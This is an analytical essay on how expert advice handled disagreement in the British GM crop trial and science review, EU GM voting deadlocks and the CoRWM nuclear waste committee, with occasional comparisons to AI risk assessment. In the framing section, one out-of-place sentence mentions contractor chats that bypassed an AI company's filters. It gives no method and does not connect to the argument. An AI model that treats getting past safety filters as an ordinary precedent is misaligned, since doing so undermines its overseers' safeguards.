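The first full trial took place in Britain in 1998–99, at the height of the dispute over GM food. Ministers often said that decisions should rest on "sound science". *The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing from the publicly funded ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, disputed this for much the same reasons as Stirling, whose work it partly drew on. But it added that several sets of assumptions may be equally reasonable without every set being as good as any other.

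Stirling ran the trial with Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a campaign group concerned about genetic modification, and they published the results as *Rethinking risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 1999). The food company Unilever paid for the trial. The work took two researchers about six person-months over fifteen months. A "round table" of groups with widely different views of GM crops oversaw it.

The twelve participants came from biotechnology and food companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities, and environmental and other public interest groups. They all scored six ways of growing oilseed rape: organic farming, integrated pest management (which aims to control pests with less spraying), conventional intensive farming, and GM rape under three different sets of rules. They then added 18 options of their own.

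The twelve participants defined 117 criteria between them, or about ten each. None of them, including those from government and industry, thought the official assessment of GM crops covered all of their criteria. Some gap is to be expected, because regulators have limited legal powers and people invited to list whatever matters will usually name a few things outside any regulator's remit. Still, an official finding of "safe" answered a narrower question than any participant was asking, including those who supported the crops.

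### What divided them

Stirling and Mayer found that the participants differed mainly in how they framed the GM dispute, including which issues they included, how they defined them, and how they thought an option's performance should be judged. Technical uncertainty mattered but was not the main factor, and differences in weights, which reflect participants' priorities, explained only part of the rest.

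The developer and the critic have so far used the same two criteria. Suppose the developer adds a third, how easily the company could reverse its decision, and scores release 10, staged release 70 and holding back 100 on it. If all three criteria count equally, the totals become 62.5, 73.3 and 67.5. Release drops from first place to last and staged release wins, although the developer's earlier scores haven't changed and catastrophe and benefit still have equal weight. The developer and the critic could also no longer swap weights, because the critic has none for the new criterion.

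Some framing choices are less obvious than a missing criterion. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, a 2004 article on public attitudes to GM food, points out that risk assessors normally assume organisations will follow the rules. A seed company and a campaigner could agree on what happens when farmers leave the required gap between fields, but score the same crop differently because only one of them expects farmers to leave it. The contractor chats that bypassed Anthropic's filters are a similar case.

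Stirling and Mayer also cite the trial as evidence that members of scientific advisory committees generally hold radically different views about which issues to include, even though the committees emphasise common ground. This is plausible, but only some of the twelve participants sat on such committees, so the trial alone can't show what members generally think.

The finding about framing calls for caution for two reasons. First, the line between framing and weights is partly a matter of convention, because leaving out a criterion has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of zero. Second, the interviewers invited people to invent their own criteria, which made differences in framing more likely to appear. If the researchers had imposed ten standard criteria, the same twelve people could have disagreed only through their scores and weights.

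The finding still has practical value, because giving a criterion zero weight is different from never having thought of it. If framing caused much of the dispute, more field trials and better risk communication would have left much of it unresolved. Regulators would have needed to ask people, before the assessment began, what it should cover.

### What they shared

Although Stirling and Mayer designed the exercise to bring out differences, they found several points of agreement between the camps.

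Participants with very different outlooks rated organic farming clearly above the GM options on environmental criteria. It also tended to rank highest when they counted all their criteria, although some disagreed. A regulator could not have reached that result, because the official question was whether a particular GM crop was acceptable, and nobody had to compare the crop with other ways of farming.

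The environmental result deserves more confidence than the overall one. If people chosen for their opposing views agree on something, the agreement is unlikely to be due to who was invited. But the overall result, "tended to come out best", depends partly on how many participants held each view, and with twelve hand-picked participants, inviting two or three different people could have changed it.

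In the trial, only the government's advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, which were government policy at the time, to legally binding ones. A minister would want to know that no other camp supported the policy, and could not learn this from a verdict that the crops were safe. The result doesn't prove the policy wrong, since the advisers may have known more than the others about what officials could enforce.

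Some of the most committed participants were also closer than their public positions suggested. One person in the biotechnology industry acknowledged enough uncertainty for organic farming to do as well as any GM option. One opponent of GM crops accepted that some GM options at their best might match some non-GM options at their worst. As with the developer's overlapping totals, the size of the concession depends on whether the good and bad conditions could occur together.

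Lastly, people on all sides saw value in diversity, and many favoured a mixture of farming methods over any single one. Stirling regards this as a sensible response to ignorance, since a country that depends on one method suffers most if that method has an unforeseen flaw. Mixtures aren't always possible, however. Britain could grow several kinds of oilseed rape at once (although pollen from one field may reach another), but an AI company can't both publish a model's weights and keep them secret.

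### How much weight can the trial bear?

In the peer-reviewed account, *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001), Stirling and Mayer concluded that the method was feasible and offered "modest insights" for policy, which seems about right. They made a stronger claim in *Precautionary approaches to the appraisal of risk*, calling the results more complete than an orthodox risk assessment. The results did cover more issues and alternatives. But an orthodox assessor examines a few hazards in depth, whereas an MCM participant may score a dozen subjects in an afternoon and be an expert in only one or two.

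Interviews with twelve people can reveal positions that others have missed, but they can't show how common those positions are. All twelve were specialists, so the trial gave no direct evidence about the public's views, even though public opposition was driving the dispute. The participants also had little chance to argue with one another. More debate might have changed their scores, although the sceptics and worriers who spent eight weeks debating AI risk in 2023 hardly changed their minds.

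A more basic objection is that adding up weighted scores assumes enough of one good thing can make up for a lack of another. Someone who thinks it wrong to alter a plant's genes, whatever the harvest, can't express that in a weighted sum. In the trial, such a person could only exclude the GM options and explain why. The developer's sum has the same problem, because with equal weights a 20-point gain in benefit cancels a 20-point loss in safety from catastrophe, however dangerous the option already is. The principles in the current software help, but only if participants think to use them.

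Stirling and Mayer also had a stake in the outcome. Stirling had invented the method and was already a critic of narrow risk assessment, and Mayer worked for a group that campaigned on GM crops. It suited them both to find that organic farming did well and that official assessments could not detect this. The University of Sussex now owns the software and plans to offer it by subscription.

Participants set their own scores and weights and reviewed the results before settling on final values, so the researchers could not easily misrepresent anyone's preferences. But the researchers chose the twelve participants and the six basic options, and decided which patterns to report. The best check would be for supporters of GM crops to repeat the trial with the same six options and participants they chose themselves.

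### From specialists to citizens, and from crops to climate

Later projects dealt with some of these weaknesses. The University of Sussex's *Case studies* describes one on the shortage of kidneys for transplant. Four panels of twelve Londoners with no special knowledge worked through the method over several weeks, alongside a separate process for experts. Despite wide disagreement, some policies ranked clearly above others.

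In 2012 a team at the University of East Anglia used MCM to compare ways of tackling climate change. Some involved climate engineering, deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight back into space. The team interviewed specialists and convened panels of citizens. According to the University of Sussex, participants were very uncertain and disagreed widely on many points, but climate engineering proposals consistently did worse than ways of cutting emissions, such as renewable energy.

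Earlier, narrower assessments of climate engineering had given a very different impression. If an analyst compares only mirrors in space with particles in the stratosphere, one of them has to come first. As with organic farming in the GM trial, the result depended on including the alternatives. Whoever draws up the list therefore has considerable power, because they can change how strong an option looks by choosing whether to include strong competitors. MCM reduces that power by letting participants add options, but doesn't remove it, because an option that only one person adds is scored only by that person.

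## How did verdicts and open reporting fare in GM crop policy?

The oilseed rape pilot was research that no government had to act on, but governments did have to decide which GM crops farmers could grow and companies could sell. The European Union bases these decisions on a scientific agency's verdict about each crop. In 2003 Britain, then an EU member, came closer to mapping disagreement and uncertainty with a review that reported where scientists agreed, where they differed and what nobody yet knew.

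### How the EU decides

When a company wants to sell a GM crop in the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives an opinion on whether the crop is safe. The member states then vote on a draft decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) traces the case of T25, a maize that tolerates the herbicide glufosinate.

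BASF applied in March 2024 to renew permission to sell T25 maize in the EU for food and animal feed, but not to grow it there. In August 2025 EFSA concluded that T25 was as safe as conventional maize for people, animals and the environment. The member states voted in December 2025 and again in an appeal committee in January 2026, but neither vote produced the required majority for or against. The European Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw its draft approval, but the Commission approved the maize in March 2026.

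The states can approve or block a crop only with a "qualified majority", meaning at least 55% of the countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Suppose countries with 30% of the population vote for a crop, countries with 45% vote against it, and the rest abstain. Neither side has reached 65%, so the Commission decides, and it usually follows EFSA. LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) describes abstention as a soft form of approval, because it helps prevent a blocking majority while letting a government deny that it made a decision. Germany, the most populous member, has often abstained.

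EU member states usually deadlock when they vote on GM crops, and CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* calls "no opinion" the customary outcome. In December 2003 they failed to agree on a GM sweetcorn, in what some saw as the first test of new EU rules, according to Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* (2003). In December 2025 the Commission approved four more crops after votes that also ended in deadlock.

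*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) analysed votes from 2003 to 2015 and found that the result depended mainly on which countries were voting. The crop's characteristics and intended use had no apparent effect. If EFSA's opinions were persuading governments, the votes would probably have varied from crop to crop, so the finding suggests that the deadlock was not about particular scientific findings. It doesn't show that EFSA has no influence, because the states vote on crops that EFSA has already cleared, and they might well unite against one it had found unsafe.

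A similar check would be useful for AI. If some assessors always favour release and others always oppose it, whatever the tests of a particular model find, more tests are unlikely to make them agree.

### Two ways around the deadlock

In 2015 the EU passed a law that lets member states ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop. A government that didn't want a crop in its own fields no longer had to stop it everywhere, which should have made agreement easier. Smart and colleagues expected a qualified majority to remain unlikely, and in the first test they were right. According to European Biotechnology's *EU nations go on blocking GM crops*, 17 countries had opted out by the time the states voted on growing two insect-resistant kinds of maize. Most states still voted against both crops, which EFSA had cleared about a decade earlier, but the majority was too small to block them.

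The EU grows very few GM crops. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2015)176* (2015) lists three authorised for cultivation since 1990. Only one, MON810 maize, was still authorised in 2015, and it covered about 1.5% of the EU's maize land.

The EU has changed the procedure for newer methods. A 2026 regulation on "new genomic techniques" covers plants whose breeders have altered DNA at chosen points, or added genes from plants that could cross with them anyway. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, the existing GM rules cover these plants. After that, plants equivalent to conventionally bred ones ("category 1") will be exempt from GM law once regulators verify that they qualify, and the rest will stay under the GM rules.

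This time the member states reached a qualified majority. The minutes of the Council of the EU (2026) record that six countries opposed the text and three abstained when ministers voted in April. So governments can agree about genetically altered plants, but agreeing to exempt many of them from the usual safety assessment and vote is different from agreeing to trust EFSA's verdicts. Austria objected that waiving all risk assessment for category 1 plants runs counter to the precautionary principle, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*.

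### What EFSA leaves out

EFSA's critics often raise issues it doesn't assess. In 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 189 against renewing the authorisation of another maize, NK603 × T25, although EFSA had found nothing new that would change its favourable 2015 assessment. In its *Resolution on the Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417* (2026), Parliament objected that EFSA's opinions did not address several broader environmental, economic and cumulative effects, which EFSA considers outside its remit.

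The dispute over T25 maize raised a similar problem. Glufosinate is no longer approved in the EU, so farmers there cannot use it, but they have to compete with imported maize from farmers who can. EFSA has concluded that the sprayed maize is safe to eat, but it cannot judge whether the competition is fair, and a longer safety opinion wouldn't resolve that question.

But Parliament also complained that EFSA's assessments of NK603 × T25 included no long-term toxicity studies. Whether such studies would reveal anything is a scientific question, which EFSA is better placed to answer than Parliament. Parliament's resolution combines both kinds of complaint, and a map of the disagreement could separate them so that the Commission would know which objections more evidence might answer.

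### The British science review

Britain's GM Science Review was part of a national dialogue that also included an economic study and a public debate. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired a panel of about two dozen people. They included scientists from Monsanto and Syngenta, which developed GM crops, and, according to GMWatch (2002), two nominees of groups hostile to or sceptical of the technology. Stirling was one of the two, so he writes about the review as a participant.

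According to BioWorld, the panel considered 600 scientific papers on 17 topics, many of which the public had raised. Howard Dalton, the panel's joint chair, told the Foundation for Science and Technology (2003) that for each topic, members asked what range of views existed, how good the evidence was, whether scientists generally agreed and whether the issue was unique to GM. They also asked which gaps in knowledge were important and how researchers might fill them.

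The review gave agreed verdicts where the evidence allowed them and described gaps and differing views elsewhere. According to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), the panel judged the risk to human health from existing GM crops to be very low and thought the crops unlikely to invade the countryside. But it had too little information to predict how the herbicides used with some of them would affect wildlife in the long run. It found no scientific case for banning all GM crops or for approving them all, and recommended judging each one separately.

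King said in advance that the review would be neither a red light nor a green light for GM crops. But ten days before publication, McCarthy (2003), in *Science review panel struggles to reach agreement on risks of GM technology*, reported that some members thought the civil servants' draft summary understated the risks and uncertainties described in the full report. Many people read only the summary, so a careless one could have led them to treat an open report as a verdict.

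The final report was unanimous, but Carlo Leifert, an expert on organic farming and the other nominee of the sceptical groups, had resigned about a month before publication. He told Times Higher Education that the review was ignoring too many issues and heading towards a message that there was nothing to worry about.

### An attempt to damage a member's career

Stirling later wrote that the panel's minutes documented covert attempts to damage his career. The minutes, reproduced in GMWatch's *Another Science Review Panelist complains of pressure and intimidation* (2003), are worded more cautiously. King said he understood from Stirling that someone associated with the review had not been acting in good faith, and said that if so, he deplored it. The panel agreed.

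Stirling told The Independent's *The GM plot* that someone had disparaged his research to a senior official at a major funding body because of his sceptical position on the panel. He did not name the person publicly but made clear that they were not a panel member. The Independent reported an attempt to get him dropped from a research project, while Stirling told the Open University's *GM:Science review panel* that the aim was to remove him from an advisory body. The attempt failed. The public evidence is Stirling's own account, which King took seriously enough to put on record.

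Assessors can't report disagreement if people are afraid to disagree. This is a particular worry when an AI company employs its own assessors. Anonymous answers, like those in the Delphi study, would give some protection but make it harder for readers to spot conflicts of interest.

### What ministers decided

The most important gap the panel identified was the effect on farmland wildlife. The government had set up large field trials in 1999 to study it. Some GM crops tolerate herbicides that kill most other plants, so farmers can clear weeds more thoroughly, which leaves less food for insects and birds. In October 2003 the researchers reported that GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for many groups of wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better.

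The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decision in Parliament on March 9, 2004 (Hansard, 2004). Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU using the trials' methods. It would accept the maize in principle, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. The company would have to monitor changes in herbicide use on conventional maize, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its EU consent in 2006.

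The monitoring condition responded to a dispute over what GM maize should be compared with. Farmers commonly sprayed conventional maize with atrazine, which the EU was phasing out. Atrazine was so harmful to wildlife that almost any alternative would look good beside it. The opposition spokesman called the comparison with conventional maize "wholly invalid". Beckett replied that a new analysis by independent scientists had addressed some of these concerns.

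Her decision distinguished between crops and stated the conditions for continued approval, which is a sensible way to use conditional advice. But the science review was only partly responsible for this. The decisive evidence came from trials that began before the review, and a conventional advisory committee interpreted the results for ministers. The approval had no practical effect because Bayer abandoned the maize three weeks later, saying that government constraints had made it uneconomic, according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004).

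It is hard to tell whether the review increased trust. More than 37,000 people gave their views in the public debate, which found general unease about GM crops and widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. But the debate ended just before the panel published its report, so it didn't record the public's reaction to the report. Greenpeace still considered it too soon to say whether GM food was safe, and a group of scientists critical of GM rejected the panel's conclusions.

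People close to the panel trusted it more. Mark Avery, a panel member from the bird conservation charity RSPB, thought its reports were fair. In Times Higher Education's *Leifert walkout is 'premature'*, Pete Riley, who led Friends of the Earth's campaign against GM, said King had handled the divergent views "reasonably well". Stirling credits the open format, which let members express different interpretations without one side having to lose. Simon Bright, the panel member from Syngenta, credited King's skill as chairman. With only one such review, it is impossible to tell how much the format and the chairing each contributed.

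### The minister who liked the map

Stirling also reports that several civil servants told him results in a plural, conditional form would be "absolutely no use" in practical policy-making. When he finally presented the oilseed rape pilot's results to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she welcomed them and immediately saw the value of having different perspectives on a range of options. He concludes that the obstacle was some of the people around Mowlam, not Mowlam herself.

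Stirling is the only source for this story. He invented the method, he doesn't name the officials, and he published his account in 2010, five years after Mowlam died. Even if his account is accurate, it shows only that one minister liked the results. He doesn't describe any decision she made differently because of them. The officials' view may also have been reasonable, since they would have had to turn twelve people's preferences into one policy.

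### Were the regulators right about food?

The strongest evidence for verdicts is that those about food safety have held up. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than foods from conventional ones. Other major scientific bodies have reached similar conclusions about the GM foods on the market. This consensus doesn't guarantee that every future GM crop will be safe. But some critics still disagree with it, so a government that waited for all of them to agree would not yet have made a decision.

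Open reporting did not give weak claims about food too much standing in the 2003 review, though critics worry that it does. The panel reported no verifiable ill effects after seven years of people and animals eating GM products on a large scale. Dalton explained that the panel relied on peer-reviewed research and tended to ignore anecdotes, newspaper reports and personal opinions. It therefore reached much the same conclusion on food as the regulators, while also drawing attention to a question about wildlife that a verdict on food could not settle.

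The danger was greater in the oilseed rape pilot, which did not require strong evidence for participants' scores. It also arises when people keep using an old map. In 2004 Stirling and Mayer wrote that "serious questions" remained about whether laboratory tests could identify GM foods that cause allergies. Asking for better tests was reasonable, but a map that gave this worry the same prominence today without mentioning the later evidence would mislead readers.

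Verdicts don't remove doubtful claims from politics either. The European Parliament still disputes EFSA's safety assessments more than two decades after the agency began its work.

### Misinformation, values or corporate power?

Stirling and Mayer were replying to Derek Burke, a former chairman of the British government's committee on novel foods. Burke had published "GM foods and crops: what went wrong in the UK?" in the journal *EMBO Reports*. By their account, he thought campaigners and newspapers had misled the public, and proposed rapid responses to inaccurate claims.

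Stirling and Mayer replied that "those who choose the questions determine the answers". For example, scientists disagreed over whether the field trials should have compared GM crops with ordinary crops or with conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Stirling and Mayer also cited research in which people thought campaign groups, like companies and governments, were biased, but valued the groups for raising issues that others would not. In another study, people who supported GM food tended to trust the food industry and favour free markets, while those who rejected it had less confidence in the industry and worried more about nature.

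Burke's explanation works better for claims that evidence can refute, such as the claim that approved GM foods are poisonous, than for the opposition as a whole. Beckett told Parliament that, according to the public debate, people not previously engaged with the issue seemed to become more hostile as they learned more. This is evidence against the view that they simply lacked information, though how strong it is depends on what they had been reading.

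Much of the conflict may have been about values and corporate power, which neither verdicts nor open reporting could settle. For *The Politics of New Agricultural Technologies*, Jones (2004) interviewed people active in the British dispute and examined how their views of industry, science and government had shaped it. GM technology also helped change the seed industry, because companies could protect their seeds as intellectual property. Someone who objects to a few companies controlling the world's seeds has no reason to change her mind when she learns that a particular maize is safe to eat. Likewise, someone who objects to a few companies controlling advanced AI may still object after their latest model passes its safety tests.

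The EU votes fit this explanation fairly well. In 2015 the European Commission acknowledged that governments' objections were not only about safety. A speaker in a European Parliament (2015) debate pointed out that farmers feed GM products to their animals even in countries that vote against them. If those governments believed the feed was dangerous, they would presumably try harder to stop its use.

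The voting rules probably contribute too. A government can please voters by opposing a crop, or avoid the issue by abstaining, and still expect the Commission to approve the imports its farmers need. In 2017 the Commission proposed changing the rules of the appeal committee to make governments more accountable. The governments and Parliament never adopted it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

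Even if advice can't settle a conflict over values, it can help a government respond to it. Unlike a safety verdict, a good map of the disagreement would show that some of the remaining opposition is about patents, or about who pays if GM pollen reaches an organic farm. Ministers could then consider changing the law instead of commissioning another feeding study. Beckett's 2004 statement included some measures of this kind. She proposed a code of practice, with legal backing, to limit the mixing of GM and other crops. She also promised to consult on compensation for farmers who lost money through no fault of their own, and said the GM industry would have to pay for it.

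## How did Britain's nuclear waste committee get from many views to one recommendation?

In 2003 Britain also set up a committee on nuclear waste, another subject on which much of the public distrusted official science. The GM science panel could report a disagreement without resolving it, but the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) had to recommend what to do with waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years, and in some cases hundreds of thousands. It recorded a wide range of views and in 2006 gave ministers one recommendation, with conditions.

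### Why the government started again

CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), the committee's final report, describes how British policy on nuclear waste had failed for thirty years. Local protests ended test drilling for a place to bury the most radioactive waste. Trade unions, Greenpeace and protesters abroad put an end to dumping at sea. Councils and residents in eastern England defeated plans to bury less radioactive waste there. Finally, Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste body, asked to build an underground laboratory at Sellafield, the complex in west Cumbria that stores most of the waste. The government refused in 1997, after a long public inquiry, and was left with no plan.

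Each time, officials had picked a technical solution and tried to impose it. Ministers therefore told CoRWM to find a solution that would "inspire public confidence" as well as protect people and the environment. Its members included a physicist, a professor of environmental law, a former army colonel and a former chair of Greenpeace UK. The chairman, Gordon MacKerron, was an economist at the University of Sussex, where Stirling also worked.

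The committee, CoRWM, could have used Deliberative Mapping, a method related to multicriteria mapping in which citizens and specialists appraise the same options side by side. *Citizens and specialists deliberate options for managing the UK's legacy* (Burgess, Chilvers and colleagues, 2004) reported to CoRWM on a trial of the method by a team that included Stirling. CoRWM instead chose ordinary multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA), with one set of scores and one set of weights. Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, think this was partly because people in the field had already used MCDA at nuclear sites and in Nirex's search for a site. They add that CoRWM never surveyed the full range of possible methods.

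### Fourteen options and 27 sub-criteria

CoRWM began with 15 options. After discussing the list at several meetings, its members rejected firing the waste into space, burying it in ice sheets and several others. All but one of the rejections were unanimous (two members wanted to keep disposal under the seabed). They then divided the surviving options into 14 variants. Five were shallow facilities for waste from dismantled reactors. The other nine could take high-level waste, the intensely radioactive residue from reprocessing used fuel:

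- **Storage:** six kinds of store, above or below ground, at existing sites or in one central place, and with different levels of protection against attack.
- **Geological disposal:** burying the waste 200 to 1,000 metres down and sealing the repository as early as possible.
- **Phased geological disposal:** burying it in the same way but leaving the repository open for up to 300 years, so that people can change their minds.
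- **Deep boreholes:** a less developed technique that would make the waste even harder to reach.

The committee drew up 27 sub-criteria under 11 headings, based mostly on what the public and interested organisations said mattered to them. In December 2005 specialists met in workshops and scored the options on each sub-criterion. Fewer people from environmental groups came than the committee had hoped, especially to the workshop on safety. The committee acknowledges that this may have made the specialists seem more in agreement than they otherwise would have.

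The members set the weights themselves, in public, after studying the priorities of citizens' panels, schools, nuclear communities and national organisations. As in multicriteria mapping, a weight reflected how much the gap between the best and worst options mattered. Noise and traffic got a very low weight because they depend mainly on the site, and nobody was choosing a site yet. The table shows the members' percentage weights for high-level waste beside those from a later test based on environmental groups' views.

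| Criterion | Members' weight | Weight in the environmental groups' test |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity, such as noise and traffic | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Jobs and the local economy | 0.9 | 0.6 |

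Two of the 11 headings are missing. The committee handled cost separately because the estimates were so uncertain, and found that disposal still ranked above storage even when it used the highest cost estimate for disposal and the lowest for storage.

The model also had no heading for public safety after 300 years. The members wanted to compare stores and repositories over a period when both would be working, and they doubted that any institution could look after a store for longer than that. The model therefore left out the periods when a repository might leak and when an abandoned store almost certainly would. CoRWM instead judged the very long term mainly by asking scientists how confident they were that buried waste would stay put.

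With the members' weights, phased disposal ranked first for high-level waste, just ahead of geological disposal. Boreholes ranked third, above all six kinds of store. The disposal options did well mainly because the specialists thought they would be safer in the first 300 years and leave less work to later generations. Phased disposal ranked first because the specialists also considered it very flexible.

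### The environmental groups' test

The analysts then varied the weights and scores to see whether the order would change. For each sector, such as the nuclear industry or environmental groups, they combined the most extreme views they had received. The environmental groups' combined views were by far the hardest test for disposal.

The analysts changed scores as well as weights. Many environmentalists thought that a leaking repository would be a heavy burden on future generations, so the analysts lowered the disposal options' burden scores to the level of the storage options. They also lowered phased disposal's flexibility score to that of geological disposal, to reflect the view that political and social obstacles would stop anyone from retrieving the waste even while the repository was open.

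Changing a score can matter much more than changing a weight. Halving the weight on burden roughly halves the advantage that disposal gets from it, and CoRWM found that disposal still won. Giving disposal and storage the same score on burden removes that advantage, whatever the weight. Someone who believes that the repository will leak disagrees with the specialists about what will happen, not about how much future generations matter, so a test that varies only the weights would miss her objection. An AI company that wants to know whether its verdict would hold under its critics' assumptions would also need to vary the scores.

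Geological disposal still came first in this test, but underground stores at existing sites were extremely close behind. Phased disposal, which had led under the members' weights, fell below some of the stores.

CoRWM treated this as good evidence for disposal, since storage did not come out ahead even in this test. It is fairly good evidence, but the test was less severe in one respect than CoRWM suggests. Flexibility's share of the total weight hardly changed (16.0 to 15.6), although CoRWM describes the test as putting much more weight on it. The weights on environment, amenity and implementation also rose, so flexibility gained only relative to safety, security and burden.

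That matters because flexibility was the best argument for stores. CoRWM calculated that, with the original scores, flexibility would need about 35% of the total weight before stores beat geological disposal. It also noticed that people sometimes seemed to care about flexibility much more than the model allowed. In the environmental groups' test, the gap was small enough that a modest further increase would probably have put a store first. So a person who doubts the repository and cares a great deal about keeping options open can consistently prefer storage. CoRWM accepts in the body of its report that its own model can be used to make a case for storage.

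The test also combined the extremes of what different groups had said, so the combination may not match what any one group believed. Multicriteria mapping would have kept each group's scores and weights together.

### Uranium was the fragile case

CoRWM repeated the exercise for other kinds of waste. The options ranked in almost the same order for used fuel and plutonium as for high-level waste. For intermediate-level waste, which is less radioactive and gives off little heat, geological disposal ranked above phased disposal because the specialists were less happy about the safety of leaving that waste in an open repository.

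The gap between storage and disposal was much narrower for uranium than for the other materials, and small changes in the weights on burden and flexibility were enough to put a central underground store first. Disposal has less benefit for uranium because it is less hazardous than the other materials, and a greater drawback because somebody may want it as fuel one day.

The final advice nevertheless treats uranium like plutonium and used fuel, by saying that if the government decides that any of them is waste, it should store it securely and then bury it. The argument about fuel no longer applies once the government has decided that it will never want the uranium. But the uranium would still be less hazardous, and a minister who read only the recommendations would not learn that this one was much less well supported than the advice on high-level waste.

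### The assessment in the round

CoRWM never meant to choose an option on the model's results alone. In April 2006 its members compared the options as wholes, drawing on months of discussion about ethics, how long stores would last and whether institutions could survive for centuries. They also considered the public's preferences, which the committee had gathered through four citizens' panels, meetings near nuclear sites, a project in 15 schools and a discussion guide that several thousand people used.

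For most of the waste, a large majority of members preferred some form of disposal, which matched the model's result. For uranium, fewer than half of the preferences were for geological disposal.

The public's answers were harder to interpret, because many people had chosen phased disposal. One member thought these people mainly wanted to be able to get the waste back. Adding them to the people who chose storage gives majorities of 61% in the citizens' panels, 61% in the discussion guide groups and 58% in the schools project. Several other members thought they mainly wanted to get on with building a repository. Adding them to the people who chose other forms of disposal gives majorities of 60%, 63% and 97%. Both readings produce a majority because each counts the people who chose phased disposal.

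Because the earlier result was ambiguous, CoRWM consulted citizens again. In this last round, they appeared to confirm that they wanted some form of disposal. Asking again was sensible, but by then citizens were commenting on draft recommendations that already favoured disposal.

### One answer, with conditions

Comparing combinations of options had not produced agreement. At a private meeting that April, one member put forward a "rough strategy", a set of proposals that people with different views might all support. The full committee then debated it clause by clause in public.

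CoRWM made 15 recommendations and asked the government to accept them as a package. It judged geological disposal the best available approach "within the present state of knowledge", but said Britain also needed a storage programme good enough to cope if the repository was late or never opened. It recommended making decisions in stages, each with a chance to reconsider, while researchers kept studying both disposal and the alternatives. Only communities that volunteered should host the repository, and they should be able to withdraw up to an agreed point.

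The recommendation is a well-hedged verdict. The sceptics got stores built to last and a series of points at which the government could stop, and the majority got a clear statement of where the waste should end up. The recommendation's conditions are about how to carry out one policy, so it isn't quite plural and conditional advice in Stirling's sense. Plural advice would also have told ministers when to choose another policy, perhaps by recommending well-protected storage if they doubted the long-term safety case or cared about flexibility above nearly everything else. The report contains all the material for such advice, but the recommendations don't include it.

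The members backed the package without agreeing on everything behind it. One had a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently shown that disposal would be safe in the long term. According to the models, people near a repository would most likely receive a negligible dose of radiation, but in the worst case, 200,000 years from now, the most exposed would receive about five times Britain's average natural background dose. This member considered that too great a risk, and took seriously a campaign group's claim that official science greatly underestimates the harm from some kinds of radiation. Most members were unconvinced by the claim because the group hadn't published the basis for its highest figures.

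They also couldn't agree on who should decide when to close the repository. All of them preferred early closure, which in practice meant at least a century away. Some wanted to recommend it, but others pointed out that phased disposal was popular with the public and wanted the host community to have a say. The committee published its preference, made no recommendation, and explained why. It preferred early closure even though its own model ranked phased disposal first for high-level waste, because most members didn't believe anyone would ever retrieve the waste.

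Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), in *Nuclear Risk Management on Stage*, call the advice "remarkably well-received". All three had worked on the MCDA, but CoRWM's own consultation supports their assessment. Regulators, unions, the industry, learned societies and much of local government supported disposal. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth Scotland and the Welsh Anti-Nuclear Alliance strongly opposed it, so the process did not win over the people who had objected most.

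### Did the committee neglect science?

Two of the committee's scientists left long before it finished its work. In early 2005 ministers suspended Keith Baverstock, a radiation health expert who had worked for the World Health Organization, and in April they dismissed him. The environment department said he had contributed too little. David Ball, a professor of risk assessment who resigned in May, said Baverstock was suffering for having spoken out. In *The UK Committee on Radioactive Waste Management*, Baverstock and Ball (2005) attacked the committee's "wayward approach". Times Higher Education's *Science lost in PR, nuclear duo warn* quotes their complaint about "a trade-off of sound science for public relations".

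They had support from a House of Lords committee, which had "no confidence in the technical ability within CoRWM itself" to understand the science, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Ministers replied that CoRWM had members with distinguished careers in nuclear health and safety and in risk assessment. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2005), Lord Jenkin asked why, in that case, one member with expertise in nuclear health and safety had been suspended and another with expertise in risk assessment had stopped cooperating.

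Some of this criticism was fair. CoRWM commissioned 31 short studies to help it narrow the list of options, and many of the expert reviews of these studies were critical. Its own evaluator thought the studies were adequate for their purpose but were written so quickly that they had little chance of meeting the reviewers' standards.

But Baverstock and Ball left before the specialists scored anything, so their 2005 article can't be used to judge the scoring. By the end the committee had consulted more than 200 technical experts, according to Physics World's *nuclear waste should be buried*. It also reached the same conclusion that most scientists in the field already held. The Royal Society had called deep disposal the best available long-term option in 1998. In January 2006 the society's *The long-term management of radioactive waste* set out the scientific issues it thought CoRWM should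 address in its final months, and the society later welcomed the committee's conclusions. Because the public and the scientists wanted roughly the same thing, it is hard to argue that public opinion pushed science aside.

In *Vox pop is no substitute for scientific expertise*, Ball (2006) wrote that he had resigned from the committee because he thought the situation was beyond hope. A badly run process can still reach a sound conclusion, but nobody can check a conclusion about the next 200,000 years.

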